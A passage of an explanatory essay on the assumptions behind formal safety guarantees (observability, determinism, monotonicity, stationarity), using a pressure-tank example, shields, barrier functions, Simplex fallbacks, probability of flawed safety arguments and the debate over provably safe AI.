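# Observability, determinism, monotonicity and stationarity: the assumptions behind formal safety guarantees, and what happens when they fail

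## What a formal safety guarantee says and what it assumes

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that operating a system in a given way prevents a given kind of harm. The proof is about a model of the system, and it applies to the real system only if certain assumptions about that system are true. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control and spacecraft among the applications where engineers already use methods that rest on such proofs.

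Formal safety guarantees developed in two fields, computer science and control theory. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), Leslie Lamport introduced the notion of safety in 1977, in work on the correctness of computer programs, to mean that "bad" things do not happen. Control theory already had a tool for the same purpose, because in the 1940s Nagumo had worked out the conditions under which a moving system can never leave a given set of states.

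Four assumptions recur in these proofs:

- Observability: the available information is enough to tell apart states that call for different actions.
- Determinism: the same state and the same action always lead to the same next state.
- Monotonicity: moving in the direction called safer never increases the danger.
- Stationarity: the quantities that the proof relies on, including the point at which harm begins, do not change over time.

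### A tank that cannot burst

A tank starts at pressure 60 and bursts at 100. At each step, a machine attached to the tank either runs, which adds exactly 4 to the pressure, or stands still, which adds nothing. The operator runs the machine only if the current pressure plus 4 is below 100.

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next, which here is the pressure. The operator has two actions, run and stop. The threshold, the pressure at which harm counts as having occurred, is 100. The operator follows a decision rule, a fixed procedure that turns observations into actions. Under this rule, the operator chooses stop once the pressure reaches 96, the trigger level. The margin is the gap between the trigger level and the threshold, which is 4. The horizon is the number of steps the guarantee covers, which here is unlimited.

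From 60, the machine runs nine times and brings the pressure to 96. It then stops permanently, since 96 plus 4 is not below 100. To prove that the tank never bursts, we write p(t) for the pressure at step t and m(t) for the gauge reading at that step. The proof is by induction. The claim p(t) < 100 holds at the start, and if it holds at one step, it holds at the next.

1. At the start, p(0) = 60, which is below 100.
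2. Suppose that p(t) < 100 at some step t. The operator has only the gauge to go by, and the gauge is right: m(t) = p(t). *(Observability)*
3. If m(t) + 4 < 100, the machine runs. Running adds exactly 4, so p(t+1) = p(t) + 4, which is below 100. *(Determinism)*
4. Otherwise the machine stops. Stopping never raises the pressure, so p(t+1) is no higher than p(t), which is below 100. *(Monotonicity)*
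5. Lines 2 to 4 hold at every step with the same 4 and the same 100. The claim therefore passes from step 0 to step 1, from step 1 to step 2, and so on without end. *(Stationarity)*

People also assume monotonicity before the proof begins. Anyone who reads "below 100" as "safe" assumes that a lower pressure is never more dangerous than a higher one.

The induction covers every starting pressure below 100, while a list of the ten pressures covers only one starting point. The same form of argument also works for systems with far too many states to list.

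### Invariants

The property "the pressure is below 100" is an invariant of the tank under this rule, meaning that once it is true, it stays true. Most safety proofs consist of finding an invariant that excludes the harm. They use invariants because, as *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) explains, a robot usually has to stay safe for longer than it can plan ahead, and nobody can check an infinite sequence of steps one by one. An invariant replaces those checks with a single check that, from any state where the invariant holds, it also holds in the next state.

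Whether a set is invariant depends on the controller. "Below 100" is invariant under the operator's rule but not under the rule "always run". Control theorists therefore distinguish two terms, both defined in *On the Degree of Safety* (2026). A set is forward invariant under a particular controller if that controller never lets the system leave it. It is controlled invariant if at least one such controller exists.

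The condition "no harm has happened yet" often fails as an invariant. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the safety constraint because it has not yet hit the wall, but it will break the constraint whatever the driver does. They call the set of states that currently satisfy the constraint the constraint set. A safe set is a part of the constraint set that the system, under its controller, never leaves. In the tank, the two sets are the same because stopping takes effect at once. Where stopping takes time, the safe set is smaller and the trigger level has to be further back from the threshold.

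### Shields, barrier functions and fallbacks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) considers a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learning program controls the valve and tries to find out by trial and error how to save energy. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) points out that such a program has to try unsafe behaviour to learn that it is unsafe.

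Alshiekh and colleagues put a shield around the learning program, a component that blocks any action not proved safe in the current state. They build the shield in advance from a formal statement of what must not happen and a rough finite model of how the water level can move. Together these define a game with 602 states. One player picks the next observation from those the model allows, and the other picks the valve setting. An algorithm computes the winning region, the states from which the second player can avoid overflow and dryness whatever the first does. At each step the shield offers the learning program only those actions that keep the game in the winning region.

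The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above level 93. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second, with no outflow, adds 6 litres, which takes the level from 93 to 99 but from 94 to 100. The winning region has the same role here that "below 100" had in the induction. The model behind it can be imprecise but must be conservative, meaning that it errs only towards overstating danger. Here, that means it must include everything the real tank can do, and it may include more.

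Control barrier functions do the same job for systems that move continuously, such as vehicles and robot arms. A barrier function h assigns a number to every state: positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames and colleagues require that in every state some available control input satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set h may fall fast. Nearer the edge the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and on the edge itself it is zero, so the system cannot cross. Nagumo's condition applied on the edge alone. Its extension to the whole set gives engineers a recipe for a controller: at each moment, apply the input closest to the one that the ordinary controller asked for, among those that satisfy the inequality.

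For a system that moves in steps, *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives the condition as h(next) ≥ (1 − η) · h(now), where η is a constant between 0 and 1. For the pressure tank, h = 96 − p. If η is 1, the machine may run as long as the next pressure is at most 96, and the tank behaves as before. If η is one half, each step may use up at most half of the remaining room below 96, and the machine stops for good at 92. If η is 0, the machine never runs. The tank is safe in all three cases, and η only affects how much the machine can run.

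The third family does not depend on trust in the main controller. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues open with this case because it has all the parts of the design: an unverified main controller (here the pilot), a monitor, and a simple backup manoeuvre that takes over. In the Simplex architecture, the best-known version, the main controller is usually complex software and the backup is a simple controller that has been proved safe.

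The monitor in such a system has to intervene before harm is certain, so it tests whether the fallback could still rescue the system after the proposed action. The simplest scheme that Hsu and colleagues describe simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback. If the simulated system comes to rest in a state known to be safe, the monitor allows the action, so a fallback may protect a system for years without ever running. If the simulation doesn't end in such a state, the fallback takes over immediately, which is safe because the previous cycle's check already covered this case. This is the same induction used for the tank, with "the fallback still works from here" as the invariant.

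These families overlap. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses barrier functions of an earlier type to find the region from which a Simplex fallback can recover. Hsu and colleagues prove one theorem that implies the guarantees for both barrier functions and fallback schemes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats all three families as special cases of a single gate between an untrusted controller and the machinery.

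Some researchers want guarantees of the same form for artificial intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it does. The verifier's result assumes that the world model is correct, just as the tank's proof assumes "exactly 4".

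### When an assumption is false

Every guarantee of this kind is a proof of a conditional statement: if the assumptions hold, the harm never happens. When an assumption is false of a real tank, the theorem is still true, but it implies nothing about that tank.

The tank may still be safe when an assumption fails. A machine that sometimes adds 3 instead of 4 violates determinism but is safe under the rule. Wan and colleagues note that, under their own theorem, an action without a certificate is not necessarily unsafe, because a system may stay safe for reasons that the certificate does not capture. A broken assumption is therefore a reason for less confidence, but not yet for alarm. How much confidence is left depends on how probable the failure was and on what else is known about the system.

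The shield for the hot-water tank has this logic built into it. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won for the shield's side if the water level does something that the model rules out, since the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model. Their correctness theorem accordingly states that the specification can fail only after the model has turned out to be wrong. But the shield allows every action in a state that counts as won whatever happens next, so once the tank has contradicted the model, the shield, as constructed, blocks nothing.

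Hsu and colleagues describe a safety guarantee as a statement of the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failures. They compare these conditions to the "operational design domain" of a self-driving car, which is the roads, weather and times of day its makers designed it for. They complain that some critics mistake guarantees for promises of "absolute safety" and then object that this standard is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the related objection that the world is too complex to model. They say that every strategy for safe AI relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, but an explicit assumption can be just as false as a tacit one, and its only advantage is that people can check it.

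### Violations that show and violations that do not

Some false assumptions can be detected while the system is running. If the gauge reads 72 and one step later reads 79, a change the model doesn't allow, something is wrong with the model or the gauge, and the operator can stop and investigate. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) presents a controller that responds to this kind of failure. In normal operation, the controller uses estimates of the full state. When a monitor signals that the estimates have become unreliable, the controller switches to a fallback that uses only the measurements that can still be trusted. The method also restricts normal operation so that the fallback is always feasible. One of the paper's examples of where a vehicle can retreat is the set of states with zero altitude and zero velocity, since a vehicle already on the ground can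 stay there with little information about its state.

Other violations can't be detected from the data before the failure. If a gauge always reads 10 too low, its readings match the model's predictions exactly until the step in which the tank bursts. The same is true if the gauge is accurate but the tank's walls have corroded so much that they give way at 90.

*Variations on Safety* (Kupferman, 2014) gives the standard definition of a safety property, under which every violation occurs after a finite run of the system and no continuation of that run can repair it. Someone who can observe the system fully can therefore always detect harm at a definite moment. The definition gives no such guarantee for a false assumption, which may stay hidden for as long as the system runs. Wan and colleagues prove that observation during operation cannot always solve this problem, because no amount of it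 can distinguish two states that produce the same observations, even if they call for different actions. The designer can rule out the dangerous state in advance, permit only actions that are safe in both states, or hand control to the fallback.

A violation may also become visible too late. In the hot-water tank, the first reading that contradicts the model can be the one that shows the overflow. A fallback helps only if it does not depend on the assumption that has just failed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha extended Simplex for this reason. The original version handles software faults well, but a physical failure can change how the machine responds, so the fallback may no longer suit it.

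Barrier functions offer some protection against small, unnoticed errors. Ames and colleagues show that controllers satisfying the barrier condition keep the system inside the safe set and also drive it back if noise or modelling errors push it out. This is very useful for a robot that strays over a line on the floor. A controller can't undo the bursting of a tank, so there the protection helps only if the designer drew the edge of the safe set well short of the bursting point.

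### Four assumptions, in different strengths

The list of four assumptions is convenient but not official. Proofs also need assumptions that don't fit neatly under any of the four headings. Wan and colleagues assume that the untrusted controller can reach the machinery only through the gate. Hsu and colleagues warn that a proof about separate time steps doesn't cover what happens between them. The headings also overlap. If running the machine adds 4 this year and 5 next year, one engineer will call the machine non-deterministic and another will call it non-stationary, but both mean that the same line of the proof fails.

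Some proofs need only a weaker form of an assumption. Line 3 of the tank's proof would still hold if running added *at most* 4. The model would then be nondeterministic, meaning that it allows several possible next states without assigning them probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues recommend such models as one remedy where the real system departs from a deterministic one. Other models do assign probabilities. The software described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles both kinds. In one test world, a program crosses slippery ground beside lava, and the shield uses the probability of ending up in the lava. In another, the program has to evade an adversary, and the shield assumes the worst case. The choice of model affects the guarantee even when every assumption is true. Hsu and colleagues note that catastrophe can still happen then if the guarantee allows a small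 probability of failure.

The guarantees also differ in whether they assume monotonicity. The proof for the pressure tank relies on one action being safe in every state. The hot-water tank has no such action, because closing the valve is safe when the tank is nearly full but dangerous when it is nearly empty. Its shield instead needs a model detailed enough to work out which actions are safe in each state.

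Hsu and colleagues call full observability "always a simplification", but consider it acceptable in many settings. Where it is not, the proof can be based on the set of states compatible with the observations so far, and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. The strength of the stationarity assumption depends on the horizon. A guarantee for the next ten steps requires the 4 and the 100 to stay constant for those ten steps, while the tank's proof, which covers all time, requires them never to change.

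## How doubt about an assumption limits confidence in the conclusion

When the assumptions behind a guarantee may be false, the risk depends on how likely they are to be false and on what happens if they are. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) develops this argument for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. Its test case is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, but the reasoning applies to any safety proof.

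### From the reported probability to the real one

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X stand for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the report's argument is sound". The reasoning has four steps.

1. The reported figure is P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. An argument can allow for errors in some of its parts, but it can't fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed.
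2. Anyone deciding whether to accept the risk needs P(X), which covers both possibilities: P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).
3. P(not A) is seldom tiny. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers never reach retraction.
4. If P(X | A) is much smaller than P(X | not A) · P(not A), the total depends almost entirely on that product.

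In their example the argument looks very solid, with a chance of one in a thousand that it is flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. This gives

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

which is just over one in a million and a thousand times the reported figure. If the report had said one in a trillion, the answer would hardly change.

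If a formal guarantee rules out harm X under assumptions A, then P(X | A) = 0, and the remaining risk is the probability that A is false times the probability of harm in that case. If there is a 1% chance that some assumption about the pressure tank is false, and the tank bursts in a tenth of those cases, the risk is one in a thousand. Better evidence about the tank can lower that risk, but a more elegant proof from the same assumptions does not change it.

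P(X | not A) is the hardest term to estimate, but for the tank an engineer can work through the cases. If the machine adds 4.5 instead of 4, the pressure climbs from 60 to 96 and the rule stops it there. If it adds 5, the pressure reaches 95, the operator calculates that 95 plus 4 is below 100, and the next run bursts the tank.

Nobody could work through the cases in this way for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, P(X | not A) × P(not A) would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 such safety arguments contained a serious error, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantive argument for a value that low.

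The collider's history gives more reason to doubt the safety arguments than to fear the machine. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the collider then under construction could. CERN replied in a 2003 report that such black holes would evaporate. A prominent theorist questioned the evaporation theory in 2004, and CERN commissioned a new argument, which appeared in 2008. So P(not A) was clearly not negligible. But the conclusion that the collider was safe outlasted several of its justifications, and a flaw in a safety argument is only weak evidence of danger.

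### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory (T), its model of the particular case (M) and its calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) · P(M | T) · P(C).

A theory or model is adequate if it predicts the relevant features to the required precision. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is adequate for most engineering even though it is false in general.

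Calculations fail more often than people expect. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Java's standard search routine contained a bug for nine years that appeared only with very large lists. Models fail too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was incomplete, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heat.

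Observability, determinism, monotonicity and stationarity are normally part of the model, because they describe a particular system, such as a specific gauge, machine or set of walls. A gap in the theory can still undermine them. Before physicists discovered radioactivity, for example, no one could have known to measure radioactive heat.

A computer-checked proof brings P(C) close to 1, at least for the proof itself, but does not change P(T) or P(M | T). With P(T) = 0.999, P(M | T) = 0.98 and P(C) = 0.99, the chance of a flaw is about 3.1%. Raising P(C) to 1 reduces it to 2.1%.

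### Objections to the argument

Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument may be as likely to lower a moderate estimate of the probability of catastrophe as to raise it. But if the reported probability is one in a billion, doubt raises it, because almost any value of P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, is higher than that. If a proof puts the probability at zero, doubt cannot lower it.

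A second, independent argument reduces the doubt, which answers the objection that no amount of work could ever make a risk acceptable because every argument might be flawed. If each of two independent arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The 2008 collider paper has this structure. Black holes should decay quickly. If they don't, they would have to shed their electric charge rapidly for the collider's to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays are harmless, and known physics makes that unlikely. If they do shed it rapidly, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The remaining doubt can be acceptable if its contribution to the risk is small relative to the stakes. Independence is a demanding condition, however. Two proofs about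 the tank that rely on the same gauge are not fully independent, because any doubt about the gauge applies to both.

The argument also seems to prohibit every action, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world, and the expected losses cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the estimate rises about a hundredfold, from one in a billion to one in ten million.

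### How several doubts add up

A guarantee with several assumptions is sound only if all of them hold. The probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. This limit, called the union bound, holds because the sum counts every case of failure at least once, and cases where several assumptions fail together more than once. Adams and Levine state the same result for logic, where the uncertainty of a validly derived conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties.

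Suppose an engineer has a 2% doubt about observability, 1% about determinism, 0.5% about monotonicity and 3% about stationarity. The chance that at least one assumption is false is at most the sum of these, 6.5%. It is 6.4% if the four are independent, and 3% if the other three fail only when stationarity also fails. The engineer can therefore say, without knowing how the failures are related, that the probability of harm is at most 6.5%.

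Small doubts about individual assumptions can add up to certainty that the conclusion is false. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each statement "this ticket loses" is 99% certain, but the conclusion that all the tickets lose is certainly false. Long arguments are vulnerable because each step can add to the chance of error. One influential analysis for an earlier American collider used about 30 steps to put the risk of catastrophe below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

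Engineers use the same sum in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this the "sum of doubts" method and describes it as simple and relatively pessimistic. It suits short arguments whose parts are all nearly certain.

Doubt also accumulates over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved safe for n steps within the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, this lower bound falls to about 37% in under twelve days. Over an unlimited horizon, like the tank's, the bound falls to zero.

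### Whether a proof can be about a machine at all

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic doubt in 1988. In *Program verification*, he argued that the term confuses algorithms with programs running on computers. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but no deduction can establish what a running program will do, because it is part of a physical process. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was not even theoretically possible.

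The claim caused a bitter dispute, though the two sides agreed more than their tone suggested. Fetzer (1990) distinguished between an "absolute" guarantee of performance and "relative, inconclusive evidence" about it, and wrote that the question is how confident we need to be. Paulson (2025), on the other side, notes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that people who verify a security system usually assume that its encryption is unbreakable. He writes that such assumptions need attention, but not necessarily a formal proof. Fetzer was right that a proof alone can't establish how a machine will behave. Proofs about machines can still be useful, because the formula for P(X) allows any degree of confidence between certainty and ignorance.

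### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

People later had the same disagreement about AI, where the stakes were higher. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a guarantee that depends on a world model, which has to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification and overestimate those effects where feasible. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physics rank higher still. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, asking for systems in which harm is impossible according to the laws of physics.

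Critics reply that nobody can validate such models in the cases that matter most. For a machine that synthesises DNA, for example, whether a new sequence is dangerous depends on what the sequence does inside a human body, and no existing model describes a body in enough detail to predict that. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the body's starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that even complete knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. In the formula's terms, the critics accept that P(X | A) could be zero but say that P(not A) is large or unknown.

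Defenders answer that the model only has to be conservative, like the one behind the hot-water tank's shield. A DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list, so the proof would have to cover only the machine, not the human body. The list is then an assumption, but biologists can examine it. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a nondeterministic model, with a proof that holds for every behaviour the model allows.

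They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous AI needs a model good enough for one successful plan, while a guarantee has to cover every action it permits. It's also possible that no human could audit the AI's model.

A smaller case shows how the two sides can converge. David Manheim's 2024 post *proveably safe self driving cars* said that if all cars followed a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A commenter objected that the road might be slippery, or the software might misread its layout, and that the proof was about a "toy world". Manheim changed "have" to "cause". Another reader doubted that any verified filter on a car's actions could be strict enough to be provably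 safe and still let the car drive well.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich commented that safety in an open world can't be proved, because a system would need perfect knowledge of its own ignorance. He proposed calling the goal "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim agreed and renamed the post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. The new name makes clear that such a proof holds only if its assumptions do. Researchers still disagree about how far the assumptions can shrink for a system that deals with the whole world.

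### The dispute in 2026

ARIA, a British research funding agency, has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled a planned machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire the needed skills anyway. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA has since dropped a planned second round of projects on physical applications and moved the programme's main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA attributes this change to the pace of AI progress, not to the critics' objection. Still, the change moves the programme towards software, where people wrote the system being modelled and can inspect every line of it.

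In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new director, Ammann, writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit these carefully. She adds that anyone who relies on a proof made elsewhere needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. This is close to Fetzer's point, now treated as an engineering problem.

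Other work suggests that the audit will be difficult. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a certifiable AI system needs a world model that includes people's minds and social relations as well as physical objects. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a system is safe, because errors can also arise in observation, evaluation or execution.

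AI can write the world models too, but it is much easier to check that a model runs correctly than that it matches the situation it describes. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested AI-written models of games and of open-ended situations. Of 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The game models tended to include structure that the game did not have, while most models of open-ended situations left out structure they needed. Missing structure can hide a danger, and so can an invented way out, which can make a trap look like a safe state. Additions may be harmless if they only add bad outcomes, since that makes the model more conservative.

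## Observability: whether the rule can see the danger

A decision rule can use only the information it receives. The proof for the pressure tank assumed that the gauge is always right, but a weaker assumption is enough. Suppose the operator has no gauge, only a lamp that lights when the pressure reaches 96. The operator can't tell 60 from 80, but can still follow the rule perfectly, because both pressures call for the same action. A safety proof requires only that the operator can distinguish states that call for different actions.

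### Three definitions

Under control theory's stricter definition, a system is observable if someone who knows its equations and the actions taken can work out its state from a record of its outputs. A record can reveal more than a single output. For example, one photograph of a car shows its position, but two taken a second apart also show its speed.

A longer record doesn't always help. Suppose the tank's gauge has a fixed but unknown error b, so it reads p + b. The state is now two numbers, p and b. A tank at 96 whose gauge reads 5 too low shows 91, and so does a tank at 91 whose gauge is correct. Each run of the machine raises both readings by 4, so the readings stay identical until one of the tanks bursts.

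Linear systems have a standard test for observability. The state x is a list of n numbers that changes according to x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where u is the action, and the output is y = Cx. The system is observable exactly when n of the rows of C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ are linearly independent. For the tank with the faulty gauge, x = (p, b), A is the identity matrix and C = (1, 1). C and CA are then both (1, 1), so only one row is independent and the system is not observable.

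In 1988, Lin and Wonham gave a weaker definition of observability for supervisory control, which deals with systems that change through separate events, some of which the controller can't observe. As Wan and colleagues summarise it, two histories that look the same to the controller must never require conflicting decisions. The lamp meets this condition although it doesn't reveal the pressure. A system whose state the controller can always recover also meets it.

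Research on planning uses probabilities instead. Its standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, the probability O(z | s) of observing z in state s, and a reward for each action in each state. The planner keeps a belief b, which gives each state a probability. After action a and observation z, the new belief is

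b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / N,

where N is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the gauge reads 91 and the operator gives a 90% probability to a true pressure of 91 and 10% to 96, running the machine has a 10% chance of bursting the tank.

Beliefs also show how the definitions are related. If the belief always narrows to a single state, the system is observable in the sense of control theory. If every state that remains possible requires the same action, Lin and Wonham's condition holds even though the state is unknown. The difficult case is a belief that includes states requiring different actions.

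### Accuracy and transparency

Observability is different from sensor accuracy. The lamp is crude but sufficient, while even a very accurate thermometer cannot detect corroded walls. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, study a problem of accuracy alone. Their controller estimates the state from camera images, and they assume that each image determines the state uniquely, so the only errors come from the learned function that converts images into states. More training images can reduce these errors, but more readings from the tank's gauge cannot reveal its fixed error.

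Observability also differs from transparency to operators. Favaro' (2016), in *Safety Supervisory Control, Model-Based Hazard Monitoring, and Temporal Logic*, points out that systems with several layers of protection can hide danger from their operators, because nothing seems wrong when one barrier fails and the next one holds. Favaro' therefore proposes observability-in-depth, a principle that requires the operators' estimate of the danger to stay within a set tolerance of the actual danger, and the gap to shrink whenever a barrier fails.

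This principle covers faults that have no visible effect in normal operation. Such faults are unobservable in the control-theory sense, so someone has to look for them directly. Conversely, an automatic shield may receive every reading it needs while the operators see none of them.

### A gauge that is wrong by up to 5

Suppose the tank's gauge can be wrong by up to 5 in either direction, and the operator doesn't know the starting pressure. The true pressure is 96, but the gauge reads 91. The operator calculates that 91 plus 4 is below 100 and runs the machine. The pressure reaches 100 and the tank bursts, although the machine, the walls and the operator all behaved as the proof assumed. A reading of 95 would have led to the same result, because the original rule left no room for measurement error.

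To repair the rule, the operator treats each reading m as a range, from m − 5 to m + 5, and runs the machine only if even the highest pressure in the range is safe:

(m + 5) + 4 < 100, which means m < 91.

If m is below 91, the true pressure is below 96, so one more run leaves it below 100. The induction works again, with a trigger level of 91 on the gauge.

The drawback is that the machine may stop early. At a true pressure of 84, the gauge reads at most 89 and the machine runs. At 88, the gauge can read as high as 93, so the operator may stop the machine two runs before it would reach 96. If the gauge reads low, the machine continues to 92 or 96. At 96, the gauge reads at least 91, and the machine always stops.

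The error limit of 5 is an assumption. If the error is 6, a true value of 96 reads as 90 and the tank bursts again. A fixed limit is also a simplification, because some sensors become more accurate close to an obstacle. Even a correct reading can be out of date by the time someone acts on it.

An operator who knows that the tank started at 60 can count runs instead of reading a gauge, since nine runs bring the pressure to 96. But the count is reliable only if each run adds exactly 4. Designers who can observe less have to rely more on their model of how the system responds.

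### The two-state limit

The proof by Wan and colleagues that observation can't resolve every ambiguity also puts a number on the cost. It compares two states that require different decisions. In the tank, let x be a pressure of 91 with a correct gauge, where running is safe. Let x′ be a pressure of 96 with a gauge that reads 5 too low, where running bursts the tank. Three numbers describe the situation:

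- r is the probability that the rule admits an unsafe action in x′.
- f is the probability that the rule refuses to run the machine in x, where refusing is useless.
- δ is the total variation distance between the observations in the two states. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any set of observations. It is 0 if the observations are equally likely in both states and 1 if they never overlap.

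The theorem is that r + f + δ ≥ 1. The proof takes three steps.

1. Running is unsafe in x′, so the rule admits it there with probability at most r.
2. The rule depends only on the observations and perhaps on a random number. Its probability of admitting a run therefore differs by at most δ between the two states, so in x it is at most r + δ.
3. By the definition of f, the rule admits a run in x with probability 1 − f. So 1 − f ≤ r + δ, which rearranges to the theorem.

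With the faulty gauge, δ is 0. The repaired rule never runs the machine at a reading of 91, so r is 0 and f has to be 1, which means the machine stops even when the pressure really is 91. For a rule that tosses a coin, r and f are both one half. If δ were 0.3 and the designer accepted a 1% risk of a wrong admission, the rule would refuse unnecessarily at least 69% of the time. The limit applies to both simple rules and the best possible statistical method. Lin and Wonham's condition is the case δ = 0.

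More observations help only if they carry information about the difference. Suppose the gauge has no fixed error, but each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. For true values of 91 and 96, δ is then about 0.38 after one reading and about 0.98 after 22, which lets a good rule keep both r and f below 1%. If the gauge instead has a fixed unknown error, δ stays at 0 however many readings are taken.

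The tank can still operate safely in the two ways mentioned earlier. Testing the gauge against a known pressure before each shift rules out the ambiguous state. Or, if the machine has a slow setting that adds 2, one slow run is safe in both states because it takes the pressure to 93 or 98. The machine then has to stop, since a second slow run could burst the tank.

### A jet that seemed to be in the air

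In September 2008 the crew of a Learjet 60 tried to abandon a takeoff in South Carolina after tyres burst. The jet ran off the end of the runway, and four of the six people on board died.

A sensor called a squat switch detects whether a jet is on the ground or in the air. The jet's systems need this information because reverse thrust helps to stop an aircraft on the ground but can be disastrous in flight. In one case, debris from the tyres damaged the switch's circuit, and the jet's systems wrongly registered that it was airborne. The thrust reversers folded away, and the engines pushed the jet forwards while the pilots were commanding reverse thrust.

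This was the two-state problem in practice, because a jet in flight and a jet on the ground with a damaged switch gave the same signal but needed opposite actions. Blocking reverse thrust is safe in flight, but here it made the overrun worse. The switch was not the only cause of the accident, since the tyres had failed first and the crew had rejected the takeoff at high speed.

Favaro' traces the escalation to a hidden error in the logic of the engines' digital controller. She compares the jet's motion under the controller's output with the motion the pilots' inputs called for, and treats the difference as a violation of observability-in-depth. She also defines one measure of danger using the squat switch's history, not just its current signal. A history can distinguish states that look the same in the latest reading, as the two photographs of the car did.

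### Tracking every possible state

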